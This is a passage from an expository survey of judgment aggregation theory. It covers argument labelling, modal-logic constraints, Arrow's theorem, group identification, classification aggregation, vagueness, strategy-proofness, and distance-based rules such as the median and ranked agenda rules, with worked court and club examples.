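Awad and colleagues study people who accept the same attacks but evaluate the arguments differently. Each person labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument must be "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in". Choosing the most common label for each argument can violate these conditions. In the contract case, let "valid" and "not valid" attack each other, as do "breach" and "no breach", and let "not valid" and "no breach" both attack "liable". With the three judges' votes, the most common label is "out" for "not valid", "no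 breach" and "liable". But "liable" has no other attackers, so it should be "in". They also prove impossibility theorems for other rules, and identify restrictions on the graph under which the most common labels are always consistent.

### Constraints in modal logic

Both kinds of disagreement involve a graph and labels on its vertices, and modal logic can describe the two together. The symbol □ stands for "necessarily", and ◇ for "possibly", so ◇p is true at a vertex if p holds at one or more of the vertices to which it has an edge. Endriss and Grandi distinguish three levels at which a rule can preserve a formula:

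- *World*: with fixed labels, if the formula is true at a vertex in every individual graph, it is true at that vertex in the collective graph.
- *Model*: with fixed labels, if the formula is true at all vertices in every individual graph, it is true at all vertices in the collective graph.
- *Frame*: if the formula is true at all vertices of every individual graph whatever the labels, the same holds for the collective graph.

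Frame preservation is the same condition as collective rationality in the earlier theorems, for graph properties that a modal formula can express. For example, "p → ◇p" is true under all labels exactly when the graph is reflexive, and "◇◇p → ◇p" exactly when it is transitive. Some properties, such as completeness, have no such formula. Preservation at the world level implies preservation at the model level, which implies preservation at the frame level, but the reverse implications do not hold.

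Every unanimous rule preserves reflexivity, and therefore "p → ◇p" at the frame level. At the model level, even the intersection rule does not preserve this formula. Suppose there are two vertices, x and y, and p holds at both. One person submits the edges (x, y) and (y, y), and another submits (y, x) and (x, x). In both graphs, every vertex has an edge to a vertex where p holds, so the formula is true everywhere. The intersection has no edges, so the formula is false everywhere. Oligarchies likewise preserve "◇◇p → ◇p" at the frame level but not at the model level.

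The positive results hold even at the world level. They concern formulas that contain only one kind of modal operator once they are rewritten so that negation applies only to labels. If the rewritten formula contains no ◇, deleting edges can never make it false, so any rule whose outcome is always part of somebody's graph preserves it. Oligarchies and rules with a veto are examples. If the rewritten formula contains no □, adding edges can never make it false, so any rule whose outcome always contains somebody's whole graph preserves it. The union rule is one example.

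Rules that always copy one of the individual graphs preserve every modal formula, but unlike in the propositional case, some other rules do too. For example, a rule for two people could copy person 1's graph, except that it returns the empty graph when person 1 submits only the edge (x, y) and person 2 submits only (y, z). In that case, each vertex has no outgoing edges in at least one person's graph, so the same formulas are true at that vertex in that graph as in the empty graph. Any formula true at a vertex in both people's graphs is therefore also true there in the empty graph.

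The conditions on argument labels are also modal formulas, if one reverses the edges so that each argument points to its attackers.

| Condition | Formula | Rewritten | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted argument has only rejected attackers | in → □out | not in, or □out | □ |
| An argument with an accepted attacker is rejected | ◇in → out | □(not in), or out | □ |
| An argument with only rejected attackers is accepted | □out → in | ◇(not out), or in | ◇ |
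| A rejected argument has an accepted attacker | out → ◇in | not out, or ◇in | ◇ |

Oligarchies preserve the first two properties. Endriss and Grandi suggest that the result about □ also covers the third, but rewriting the third property produces a ◇, and an oligarchy can violate it. If two oligarchs reject an argument because of different accepted attackers, the intersection of their graphs leaves the argument with no attackers, so it should be accepted.

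For all four conditions together, Endriss and Grandi offer only the rules that copy somebody's graph. But the union rule also works if everyone's graph fits the same labels. The first two conditions hold because every attack in the union comes from somebody's graph, and the other two hold because the union contains everyone's graph. This agrees with the result about stable extensions, where the set of accepted arguments determines all the labels. For preferred extensions the union rule can fail, because people who accept the same set may disagree about which other arguments are out or undecided, and a larger set may become admissible when the group combines their attacks.

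## Carrying the theorems over to other problems

Many aggregation problems, such as a society deciding who counts as a member or a committee sorting projects into categories, are not about propositions or graphs. To apply the theorems about judgments to such a problem, one writes it as an agenda or a feasible set, checks which of the theorems' conditions that agenda or set meets, and makes sure that each axiom means the same in both settings. The theorems then determine which rules satisfy the axioms.

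### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgments

Dietrich and List worked through these steps for Arrow's theorem with strict rankings. Their agenda contains "x is better than y" and its negation for every ordered pair of different alternatives. The logic makes "better than" transitive and requires that of any two different alternatives, exactly one is better than the other. Every complete and consistent judgment set therefore describes exactly one strict ranking, so a rule for aggregating rankings is also a rule for aggregating judgments.

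The agenda is totally blocked, because conditional entailments connect all the comparisons. This chain from a proposition to its negation shows the extra premise that each step needs:

| From | Given | To |
|---|---|---|
| x is better than y | y is better than z | x is better than z |
| x is better than z | y is better than x | y is better than z |
| y is better than z | z is better than x | y is better than x |

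Each row has its own extra premise, so nobody has to accept "x is better than y" together with its opposite. The agenda is also even-number negatable, because negating the first two members of the cycle "x is better than y", "y is better than z", "z is better than x" gives the ranking z above y above x.

It remains to match the conditions.

| Arrow's theorem for strict rankings | Theorem about judgments |
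|---|---|
| there are at least three alternatives | the agenda is totally blocked and even-number negatable |
| the group's preference is a strict ranking | the group's judgments are complete and consistent |
| if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | unanimity |
| the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y | independence |

The last row is correct only because there are no ties. Anyone who does not accept "x is better than y" accepts "y is better than x", so the list of supporters shows how everyone ranks the pair.

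Dietrich and List consider the objection that a preference is closer to a desire than to a judgment. They reply that one can read a person's judgment set as the propositions about the group's preference that this person wants to be true. Their translation covers only rankings, so it does not apply to rules that use how strongly people prefer one alternative to another.

### Rankings with ties

Rankings that allow ties are expressed with the relation "at least as good as". The agenda still meets both conditions, but Dietrich and List note that the axioms no longer match Arrow's. Independence becomes stronger than Arrow's condition, as it does in Endriss and Grandi's version for graphs, because a vote for "x is at least as good as y" may express either strict preference or indifference.

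The unanimity condition also becomes stronger. Suppose the group copies person 1's ranking and breaks any ties alphabetically. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But if everyone is indifferent between x and y, everyone accepts "y is at least as good as x", while the group ranks x above y and so rejects it. The theorem about judgments therefore doesn't apply to this rule, though Arrow's theorem does.

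Mongin describes two ways to recover the full theorem. Dokow and Holzman treat a tie as an abstention, which first gives Gibbard's theorem about oligarchies. Adding Arrow's requirement that the group's indifference be transitive then leaves only one oligarch, because two oligarchs who disagree can violate the requirement, as the example of Gibbard's theorem showed.

Dietrich's 2016 approach instead changes independence so that the group's judgment on a proposition may depend on the votes on all propositions that count as relevant to it. If "y is at least as good as x" counts as relevant to "x is at least as good as y", independence again means what Arrow meant by it. Mongin thinks that social choice theorists may find both approaches "disappointingly roundabout".

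### Who belongs to a group

If the Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, somebody has to decide who is a Sikh. Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997) studies societies that answer such questions by combining their members' opinions. Each member lists the members he or she considers to be Js.

If every list is possible, the questions about different people are unrelated, so an odd-sized society can take a majority vote on each person. Kasher and Rubinstein also consider societies in which everyone agrees that at least one member is a J and at least one is not. If such a society has three or more members, the only unanimous and independent procedures are dictatorships. This result comes from Rubinstein and Fishburn's work on algebraic aggregation.

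With three members, this is the same as Arrow's theorem for three alternatives. The permitted lists are all three-digit strings except 000 and 111. Strict rankings of x, y and z give the same strings as answers to the questions "x above y?", "y above z?" and "z above x?". Kasher and Rubinstein show that majority voting fails when the lists are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, because each person is on two lists and the society concludes that everyone is a J. These lists correspond to Condorcet's profile of rankings.

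List checked the agenda conditions for societies of any size in a paper on a closely related problem. If everyone other than Ann and Bob is a J, then "Ann is a J" implies "Bob is not". If nobody other than Ann and Bob is a J, then "Ann is not a J" implies "Bob is". One can get from any answer to any other by alternating such steps, going through a third person where necessary. The propositions that each member is a J are jointly inconsistent, but negating two of them makes the set consistent.

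The two kinds of step come from different exclusions. If the only forbidden answer is "nobody is a J", a "yes" about one person never forces a "no" about another, and the society can use the union rule, which counts anyone on at least one list as a J. If the only forbidden answer is "everybody is a J", it can use the intersection rule, which counts only those on every list. Both rules are anonymous, so the impossibility depends on excluding both extremes.

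Letting each person decide his or her own status is also unanimous and independent, but it fails under the two exclusions. If three members each list only themselves, all three become Js. Without the exclusions, Kasher and Rubinstein derive this "liberal" rule from five axioms. One is that society may not conclude that nobody is a J if somebody considers himself or herself one, or that everybody is a J if somebody considers himself or herself not one. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, proved that three of the five axioms are enough to derive it.

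### Categories that must not be empty

Deciding who is a J means sorting people into two categories, neither of which may be empty. Maniquet and Mongin extended the problem to three or more categories. For example, a committee may distribute projects among referees and want each referee to take at least one.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ann | Bob | Cem | Ann |
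| Member 2 | Ann | Cem | Bob | Bob |
| Member 3 | Cem | Bob | Bob | Ann |
| Majority | Ann | Bob | Bob | Ann |

Every member gives Cem a project, but majority voting gives him none. Maniquet and Mongin (2016) show in *A theorem on aggregating classifications* that with at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories, every unanimous and independent rule is a dictatorship.

A companion paper by Maniquet and Mongin, *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results* (2014), derives the theorem from Dokow and Holzman's result on issues with more than two positions. Each project is an issue, and each referee is a position. The derivation has three parts, which we can follow in the example:

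- **The group never chooses a referee whom nobody proposed.** Suppose it sent project 1 to Cem although no member did. Let all members keep their choice for project 1, send projects 2 and 3 to Cem, and send project 4 to whichever of Ann and Bob they did not choose for project 1. Every member then uses all three referees. By unanimity and independence, the group sends projects 1, 2 and 3 to Cem, which leaves one project for both Ann and Bob.
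- **Conditions on pairs of projects are not enough to describe the constraint.** Any two of the first three projects may go to Ann, but not all three, because the remaining project cannot go to both Bob and Cem.
- **The set is totally blocked.** Suppose that projects 1 and 3 can go only to Ann or Bob, project 2 to Ann or Cem, and project 4 to Bob or Cem. If project 3 goes to Ann, then choosing Ann for project 1 means that project 2 must go to Cem. Similar steps connect every choice with every other.

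When there are as many objects as categories, each category receives exactly one object, so the problem is the same as filling offices when nobody may hold two. Dokow and Holzman had already solved that problem, including the case of three objects and three categories, which the derivation above does not cover.

Cailloux and colleagues (2024), in *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, drop unanimity and require only that the rule be able to put every object in every category. One person still determines the whole classification, although the rule may rename the categories. Their proof also covers two categories, except when there are only two objects. In that case, placing one object settles where the other goes, so an odd-sized group can use majority voting.

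Filmus found that the independent rules that never leave a category empty are exactly the dictatorships with renamed categories and the rules that reserve an object for each category. For example, the committee could always send project 1 to Ann, project 2 to Bob and project 3 to Cem, and decide project 4 by majority, with a fixed way of breaking ties. This rule is anonymous but ignores the votes on the first three projects.

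Letting a rule occasionally leave a category empty hardly helps to avoid dictatorship. Filmus assumes that voters draw their classifications independently from a distribution that treats all categories alike and gives every permitted classification a positive probability. If an independent rule leaves a category empty rarely enough, and no object is put in the same category nearly every time, the rule is close to a dictatorship with renamed categories. The threshold for "rarely enough" does not depend on the number of voters. The approximate theorem by Alekseev and Filmus gives this result when there are more objects than categories, but Filmus needed a separate proof when the numbers are equal.

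### Several categories for one object

*Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) lets the group put an object in several categories, but each person puts it in only one. Every object must have at least one category, and no category may be empty. The theorems above do not apply directly, because they require the group's answers to come from the same feasible set as the individuals' answers.

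In the paper's example, residents classify proposals for a city budget under Arts, Biodiversity or Climate.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Arts | Biodiversity | Climate | Arts |
| Voter 2 | Arts | Arts | Biodiversity | Climate |
| Oligarchy rule | Arts | all three | all three | all three |
| Junta rule | Arts | Arts, Biodiversity | Biodiversity, Climate | Arts, Climate |

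Both rules are unanimous and independent, and neither has a dictator. Under the *oligarchy rule*, the group adopts a category if all the oligarchs choose it, and otherwise lists the proposal under every category. The group therefore lists proposal 2 under Climate, which neither voter chose. To exclude such results, Fioravanti and colleagues require supportiveness, which means the group may list a proposal only under categories that at least one voter chose for it.

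Under a *junta rule*, the group accepts a category for an object whenever at least one member of a fixed set of people, the junta, proposes it. The junta may differ between objects and between categories. The outcome is always permitted if and only if the juntas for each object all share a member and the juntas for each category all share a member.

Supportiveness and independence also allow some rules that require two supporters for certain categories. Fioravanti and colleagues exclude these with an axiom called responsibility, which requires that whenever the group accepts a category that somebody proposed, one of its supporters can secure it alone, whatever the others submit. The rules that satisfy all three axioms are exactly the junta rules. Adding anonymity leaves one rule, which accepts every category that anybody proposes and treats all objects and all categories alike.

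This avoids dictatorship but is of limited use to a large group. With thousands of residents, almost every proposal would appear under almost every heading, just as the intersection rule leaves a large court with almost no judgments.

The winning coalitions under a junta rule do not form a filter, since two members of the junta can each win alone. For each object and category, they form a *grill*, which means that the empty coalition loses, the whole group wins, adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning, and if the union of two coalitions wins, at least one of the two wins. A family of coalitions is an ultrafilter exactly when it is both a filter and a grill. The winning coalitions, which form an ultrafilter in Arrow's theorem, thus still form a filter when the group may leave questions open, and a grill when it may give several answers.

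Infinite groups have better options here than in Arrow's setting. They can accept every category that infinitely many people propose for an object. This rule is anonymous and easy to state, whereas Arrow's conditions allow an infinite group only dictators or rules that nobody can write down. The rule violates responsibility, because a single supporter is not enough to get a category accepted.

### Which worlds are possible

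List (2006) reinterprets the problem of group identification in *Which worlds are possible?*. Each person judges which of three or more possible worlds might be the actual one, and must consider at least one world possible and rule out at least one. A judgment is then a single proposition, that the actual world is one of those the person considers possible.

List proves that only dictatorships are unanimous and independent, and finds this surprising because people usually attribute such results to several connected propositions. But although independence means that the group decides on each world separately, the ban on empty and complete lists connects these decisions.

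To see the conflict, suppose seven detectives each list one or two of three suspects, and the group keeps any suspect who is on at least t lists.

- There are at least seven votes in total, so some suspect has at least three. But the votes could split 3–2–2, so a threshold of four might leave nobody. Keeping at least one suspect therefore requires t to be at most 3.
- There are at most fourteen votes in total. They could split 5–5–4, in which case a threshold of four would keep everyone. Clearing at least one suspect therefore requires t to be at least 5.

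For n people and k worlds, the threshold must be below n/k + 1 and above n(k − 1)/k. No whole number satisfies both conditions if there are at least two people and at least three worlds.

Whether this matters depends on what the lists represent. If they represent knowledge, the actual world is on every list, so the intersection rule always returns a permitted answer. Lists of beliefs, however, may have nothing in common. List suggests that one might in that case allow the group's judgment to be uninformative or inconsistent even though the individuals' judgments are not. An uninformative judgment seems reasonable for detectives, who can report that they have not yet cleared anyone.

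### Vague words

In a nineteenth-century court case in New York, an inspector of fish oil demanded payment for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Whales counted as fish in everyday speech, but not in zoology. List and colleagues treat such competing interpretations, or *perspectives*, as voters on which sentences are true, and ask what is true overall. Three theories of vagueness then correspond to three aggregation rules:

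- **Supervaluationism** is the intersection rule. A sentence is true if it is true from every perspective, false if it is false from every perspective, and otherwise neither.
- **Subvaluationism** is the union rule. A sentence is true if it is true from at least one perspective, and false if it is false from at least one, so it can be both.
- **The epistemic theory**, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defended, is a dictatorship. One perspective is correct, even if nobody knows which.

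List and colleagues assume that the rule works for all combinations of perspectives and is unanimous and independent. They also require *sensitivity*, meaning that each perspective sometimes makes a difference. Which rules meet these requirements depends on the conditions for overall truth.

| Condition on overall truth | Rule that remains |
|---|---|
| whatever follows from true sentences is true | supervaluationism |
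| if the negations of the untrue sentences imply the negation of another sentence, that sentence is untrue too | subvaluationism |
| truth is consistent, and every sentence is either true or false | none with sensitivity; one correct perspective without it |

For example, the second condition implies that if neither P nor Q is true, then "P or Q" is not true. The first row is the oligarchy theorem, where sensitivity makes every perspective an oligarch. The second row is its mirror image, and its proof uses coalitions that can keep a sentence from being true. The last condition implies the other two, so it would require the union and intersection rules to be the same.

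The derivation shows what each theory has to give up, but not which theory is right. Supervaluationism allows sentences that are neither true nor false, subvaluationism allows sentences that are both, and the epistemic theory makes all perspectives but one irrelevant. A critic of all three can reject independence. Supervaluationism makes "the king is bald or not bald" true even when neither part is true, and some philosophers object that the truth of a compound sentence should depend on the truth of its parts.

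List and colleagues also suggest that majority voting might work when perspectives differ only in where they draw the line for one vague word, because the perspectives might then line up from left to right. But this fails once the sentences include conjunctions. For example, if three perspectives count people as bald below 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 hairs, and Ann has 15,000 hairs and Bob has 25,000, then a majority accepts "Ann is bald" and "Bob is not bald" but rejects "Ann is bald and Bob is not bald".

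| Bald means fewer than | Ann is bald | Bob is not bald | Ann is bald and Bob is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hairs | false | true | false |
| 20,000 hairs | true | true | true |
| 30,000 hairs | true | false | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

These are the votes of the three judges in the contract case, in a different order. The perspectives line up on the first two sentences, but only the middle perspective accepts the third.

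The argument for a single correct perspective also requires finitely many perspectives. With infinitely many, sensitivity still singles out supervaluationism and subvaluationism, but ultrafilters allow a classical notion of truth without any correct perspective. This matters for a word such as "tall", whose possible dividing lines form a continuum. List and colleagues leave open what ultrafilter rules would mean for the epistemic theory.

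### Translation or direct proof

Translation allows one proof to cover rankings, membership, possible worlds and vague sentences. It also helps locate the source of an impossibility. In group identification, for example, the entailments show that excluding only one of the two extreme answers would not cause the impossibility. Dietrich and List can also change the axioms for "better than" to study other relations. For partial orderings and equivalence relations, the agenda is no longer totally blocked, so the theorem that forces a dictatorship under independence and unanimity does not apply. For these relations, only rules that treat all propositions and negations alike must copy or reverse one person's judgments.

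Translating the theorems to other problems takes work. Mongin concedes that derivations from the theorems about judgments are often complex, and that standard tools from social choice theory give a direct proof of the theorem on classifications. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, also proves Kasher and Rubinstein's result directly, by studying decisive coalitions. Maniquet and Mongin also have a direct proof of their own theorem, using an ultrafilter, but argue that it would hide the connection with the problem of filling offices.

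The complaint is stronger for classifications than for group identification. For group identification, checking the agenda takes a few lines, while a direct proof has to show in some other way that one person belongs to every winning coalition. For classifications, the translation needs a more general theorem, and applying that theorem takes several lemmas.

Mongin's other reservation is that when an agenda fails the conditions, the theorems guarantee that some rule without a dictator exists, but not that it is a good one. He argues that to find rules worth using, researchers also have to study particular rules directly and identify the axioms that single them out.

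## Rules that give up independence or neutrality

On a totally blocked agenda that is not affine, a group using an anonymous and independent rule can accept only what everyone accepts and must leave the rest open. A group that needs an answer to every question can give up independence, since many rules without it are anonymous and always return consistent judgments. How much the group loses by doing so depends on what independence protects it from.

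### Agenda setting and strategic voting

A chair who controls the agenda can decide the contract case, because the premise method's verdict reverses if the group votes only on "liable" instead of on the two premises.

Dietrich shows that if a group decides each proposition independently, nobody can reverse a decision by adding or removing other propositions. This assumes that people keep their judgments when the agenda changes, and that the group always applies the same method to the same proposition. Conversely, if a rule violates independence, some proposition p has the same supporters in two profiles but different outcomes. If a chair removes everything except p and its negation, the two profiles become identical, so the rule gives the same result in both, and that result must differ from one of the original outcomes.

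Even when a rule is independent, a chair can manipulate the result by replacing "spend more on education" with a different proposition that settles the same question, as the cabinet example showed. Mongin cites work by Cariani, Pauly and Snyder in which the choice of language influences the collective judgment.

The other argument for independence is that it helps prevent manipulation by lying. A rule is immune to such manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Dietrich and List prove this in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) for rules that accept all profiles of complete and consistent judgment sets, even if the collective judgments are incomplete or inconsistent.

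One direction is simple. Suppose the rule is independent and monotonic, and the group accepts a proposition that Ann rejects. Only her answer to that proposition can affect the decision, and changing it to "yes" adds support, so the group still accepts the proposition. The reverse case works the same way. For the other direction, there are two ways in which a rule can fail:

- If independence fails, some p has the same supporters in two profiles but different outcomes. Turn one profile into the other by changing one person's judgment set at a time. At some step the decision on p changes, although the person who switches has the same view of p before and after. The group disagrees with that person in one of these two profiles, where the switch would be a successful lie.
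- If monotonicity fails, the group rejects p because one more person supports it. That person can get p accepted by submitting the old judgment set.

On a totally blocked agenda, the only non-manipulable rules are therefore dictatorships, provided that the group's judgments are complete and consistent and that it accepts each proposition in some profiles and rejects it in others. There is no need to assume unanimity, because if the group accepts p in some profile, monotonicity ensures that it still accepts p when everyone else comes to support it. Dietrich and List compare this result to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that when an election has three or more possible winners, only a dictatorship is immune to strategic voting.

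### The objection from relevance

A judge finds the defendant liable on the basis of findings about the contract and the breach. Under independence, the court cannot take these findings into account when it decides on liability. Slavkovik (2016) objects in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that this disregards the logical relations between the issues.

Defenders of independence can reply that a court which uses this information also gives its judges a way to misuse it. The strength of this reply depends on what the judges want. Dietrich and List distinguish opportunities for manipulation, which depend only on the rule, from incentives, which also depend on people's aims. An oil company owner who believes that emissions cause warming but wants a panel to deny it has a reason to lie even under majority voting. Non-manipulability guarantees honesty only if people want the group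 to agree with their own judgments. Slavkovik adds that manipulation matters when participants compete for their own ends, but not when they are experts unaffected by the result.

*Agenda separability* is a weaker requirement. If an agenda consists of two logically unrelated parts, the result for each part must be the same as if the group had voted on that part alone. Views on the contract can then influence the verdict, but views on the court's opening hours cannot.

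### Voting on the premises

Under *premise-based voting*, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and accepts the conclusions that follow. Endriss and colleagues note that the result is consistent whenever the premises have the median property, which they do if they are logically unrelated. The result is complete if the premises always determine every conclusion. In that case the rule is also anonymous, and with an odd number of voters it needs no tie-breaking.

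Supporters of the premise method argue that a group should be able to give reasons for its decisions, and that the method is better at finding the truth. The second claim relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if each member is independently more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a defendant is liable only if two premises hold, and both do. If each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other, a judge has only a 49 percent chance of finding the defendant liable. In a very large court, a direct vote on liability will almost certainly give the wrong verdict, whereas the premise method will almost certainly give the right one.

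In small courts this advantage can disappear. With three judges, if all four combinations of findings are equally likely to be true, the premise method reaches the correct verdict in 80.7 percent of cases and a direct vote in 80.9 percent. The premise method does better when the defendant is liable and worse when the defendant is not.

Premise-based voting is independent and monotonic on the premises, so nobody can manipulate the result on a premise, but a judge can still manipulate the conclusion by voting against a premise they accept. Dietrich and List point out that a judge who cares only about the verdict and thinks the defendant is not liable does at least as well by voting against both premises as by voting honestly. If all such judges do this, each premise has the same supporters as "liable", and the premise method gives the same verdict as a direct vote. Dietrich and List prove that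 the two methods are strategically equivalent for people who care only about the outcome, so the court benefits from collective reasoning only if its judges care about the reasons.

### Unanimity on conclusions

Premise-based voting can also reject a conclusion that everyone accepts, as it did for the three employees and their safety device. Mongin's theorem on atomic propositions shows that this is hard to avoid. In 2010 Dietrich and Mongin extended the theorem to any division of the agenda into premises and conclusions, as long as the negation of every premise is also a premise.

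Their rules must be independent on the premises and unanimous on all propositions. They ask whether such a rule can avoid a *dictator on the premises*, a person whose judgments on the premises the group always adopts. For groups of three or more, it cannot if and only if the agenda meets two conditions:

- chains of conditional entailments lead from every premise to every other premise, passing only through premises but using conclusions as extra assumptions if necessary;
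- some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when one negates two premises in it.

If every proposition counts as a premise, this is Dokow and Holzman's theorem. Mongin applies the general version to the court in two ways. In one, the law is fixed, and "valid" and "breach" are the premises. The only chains between different premises lead from "valid" to "no breach" and from "breach" to "not valid", so the first condition fails. Majority voting on the premises then respects unanimity, as it does with two atomic propositions.

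If the judges also vote on the law, it becomes a third premise, and both conditions hold. One loop of conditional entailments runs from "valid" to "no breach", then to "not law", "breach", "not valid" and "law", and back to "valid". Majority voting on the premises fails in the following profile.

| | Valid? | Breach? | Law? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
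| Judge 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Premise method | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All three judges reject liability, but the court finds the defendant liable. The theorem implies that replacing majority voting with some other anonymous rule for each premise would not help.

The proof follows that of the dictatorship theorem for judgments. In the step from "valid" to "no breach", for example, the group has to accept "not liable". This is now a conclusion, so only unanimity guarantees its acceptance. Mongin calls the requirement to respect unanimous conclusions "a whiff of the conclusion-based method". A defender of the premise method can again argue that the judges' agreement is spurious and that the court may overrule it.

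### Choosing the closest consistent judgments

Other rules do not require a division into premises and conclusions. The best known, usually called the median rule, picks the consistent judgment set with the smallest total *Hamming distance* to the individual judgment sets. The Hamming distance between two judgment sets is the number of issues on which they differ. In the contract case, with the questions in the order valid, breach, liable, the distances are as follows.

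| Possible ruling | From Judge 1 (100) | From Judge 2 (010) | From Judge 3 (111) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The infeasible majority string 110 would have a total of 3. The rule returns the majority judgments whenever they are consistent. Here they are not, and three rulings tie, so the verdict depends on how the court breaks ties. Putting the law on the agenda forced a dictatorship under independence, but with this rule the same three rulings still tie at 4, and the best ruling that rejects the law has a total of 6.

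Changing the measure of distance can break the tie. Slavkovik describes the *geodesic distance*, which counts steps between feasible strings. A string lies between two others if it contains every answer on which they agree, and two strings are one step apart if no other feasible string lies between them. The string 000 lies between 100 and 010, so these are two steps apart. No feasible string lies between 100 and 111, so they are one step apart, although they differ on two questions. The total distance for 111 is now 2, against 3 for 100 and 010 and 4 for 000, so the defendant is liable.

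*Reversal scoring*, which Dietrich proposed, also takes logical connections into account but gives the opposite verdict. Each of a judge's answers scores the smallest number of answers the judge would have to change to reverse it. Judge 1 could give up "valid" by changing that answer alone, so it scores 1. Giving up "no breach" or "not liable" would mean changing two answers, so each scores 2. A ruling's score is the total points of the answers it shares with each judge. The rulings 100 and 010 tie for first with 9 points each, while 111 and 000 get 8 each. Both winning rulings find the defendant not liable.

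The *most representative voter* rule is one of the rules that preserve every constraint by copying somebody's answers. It copies the person whose answers are closest to everyone else's. In the contract case, all three judges are equally representative.

The *ranked agenda rule* accepts propositions in order of support, from most to least, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. The next table restates one of Slavkovik's examples using a club with seventeen members.

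| | Hall with a stage | Hall with a kitchen | Repair the roof | Both hall and roof | Raise the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six members | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four members | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Seven members | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (10) | yes (10) | yes (13) | no (11) | yes (10) |
| Median rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranked agenda rule | no | no | yes | no | yes |

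A majority wants a hall, a majority wants the roof repaired, and a majority opposes doing both. The median rule overrides the majority against doing both, because this gives 49 agreements between the outcome and the members' answers, the most possible. The ranked agenda rule accepts the roof repair with 13 votes and the "no" to doing both with 11, so it must reject the hall. This outcome has 48 agreements.

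Both rules decide the fee by its own majority, as separability requires. The *Young rule* does not, because it removes as few members as possible to make the majority consistent. Here the dispute about buildings requires removing three members, which leaves the unrelated question of the fee tied at seven votes to seven, although it had a clear majority before.

### What these rules keep

All these rules are anonymous, apart from ties, and always return complete and consistent judgments. They all violate independence, but they differ on two other requirements.

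| Rule | Accepts every proposition that everyone accepts | Satisfies agenda separability |
|---|---|---|
| Median rule | no | yes |
| Ranked agenda rule | yes | yes |
| Most representative voter | yes | no |

The ranked agenda rule respects unanimity because it considers unanimous judgments first, and these cannot contradict one another. The most representative voter shares every unanimous judgment, but may disagree with the majority on some question, even when the questions are unrelated. If three people answer three unrelated questions 110, 101 and 011, where 1 means "yes", a majority answers "yes" to each question, but nobody answers "yes" to all three.

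The median rule can overrule a unanimous judgment if doing so avoids enough disagreements on other propositions. Suppose three people all accept p, and the agenda also contains several groups of three propositions of the form "if p, then q or r", q, and r. In every group, one person accepts the conditional and q, another accepts the conditional and r, and the third rejects all three. The majority therefore accepts p and each conditional but rejects every q and r, which is inconsistent. Keeping p adds one disagreement in each group. Rejecting p makes all the conditionals true and adds three disagreements in total. Slavkovik's version has three groups, which gives a tie. With a fourth group, the median rule rejects p.

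The median rule is also hard to compute. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding its outcome is complete for a complexity class above NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check). Premise-based voting with atomic premises takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether someone can manipulate it is NP-complete. Endriss and colleagues warn against relying on this hardness to prevent manipulation, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in practice.

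Klaus Nehring and Marcus Pivato found axioms that, under some technical conditions, single out the median rule. One axiom excludes an outcome if another outcome agrees with at least as many of the majorities above any given size, and with more of them for some size. In the club, the median rule's outcome agrees with four majorities, one of which has eleven or more votes, and the ranked agenda outcome agrees with three, two of which are that large, so neither excludes the other. Nehring and Pivato apply this test to collections of several decisions at once. They also require that if two groups share some winning outcomes, the merged group returns exactly the shared ones. Finally, adding a few voters to a sufficiently large group can at most break ties.

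Terzopoulou, Endriss and de Haan gave axioms for scoring rules that allow people to leave questions unanswered. Under these rules, the weight of a person's answers can depend on how many questions they answer.

### Whether all propositions should count alike

Neutrality is easier to give up than independence, but giving it up often achieves little. On a totally blocked agenda, independence and unanimity together imply neutrality, so a group that keeps the first two must also keep neutrality. For the court with a fixed law, however, giving up neutrality makes the intersection rule available.

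Mongin sees little in favour of systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it, and Endriss and colleagues call independence and neutrality "much more debatable" than anonymity. Slavkovik argues that neutrality is stronger than it looks, because it requires the same decision on any two propositions with the same supporters. The match may be a coincidence between unrelated propositions, or one proposition may follow from many others on the agenda while the other stands alone. She makes a similar objection to the Hamming distance, which gives every issue equal weight regardless of its logical connections.

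Giving every listed proposition equal weight lets the chair decide the contract case by adding restatements, even though the judges' opinions stay the same. If the chair adds "the defendant owes damages", which is equivalent to "liable", the verdict counts twice. The total distances become 5 for 100 and 010, and 6 for 111 and 000, which breaks the tie in the defendant's favour. If the chair instead adds a restatement of each premise, the totals are 6 for 111, 7 for 100 and 010, and 9 for 000, so the defendant is liable. To prevent this, the group could give weights to questions instead of propositions, but it would first have to agree on which propositions express the same question.

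### Estimating quantities

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the debate to variables with more than two values, such as temperatures or prices. They begin with an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198 pounds.

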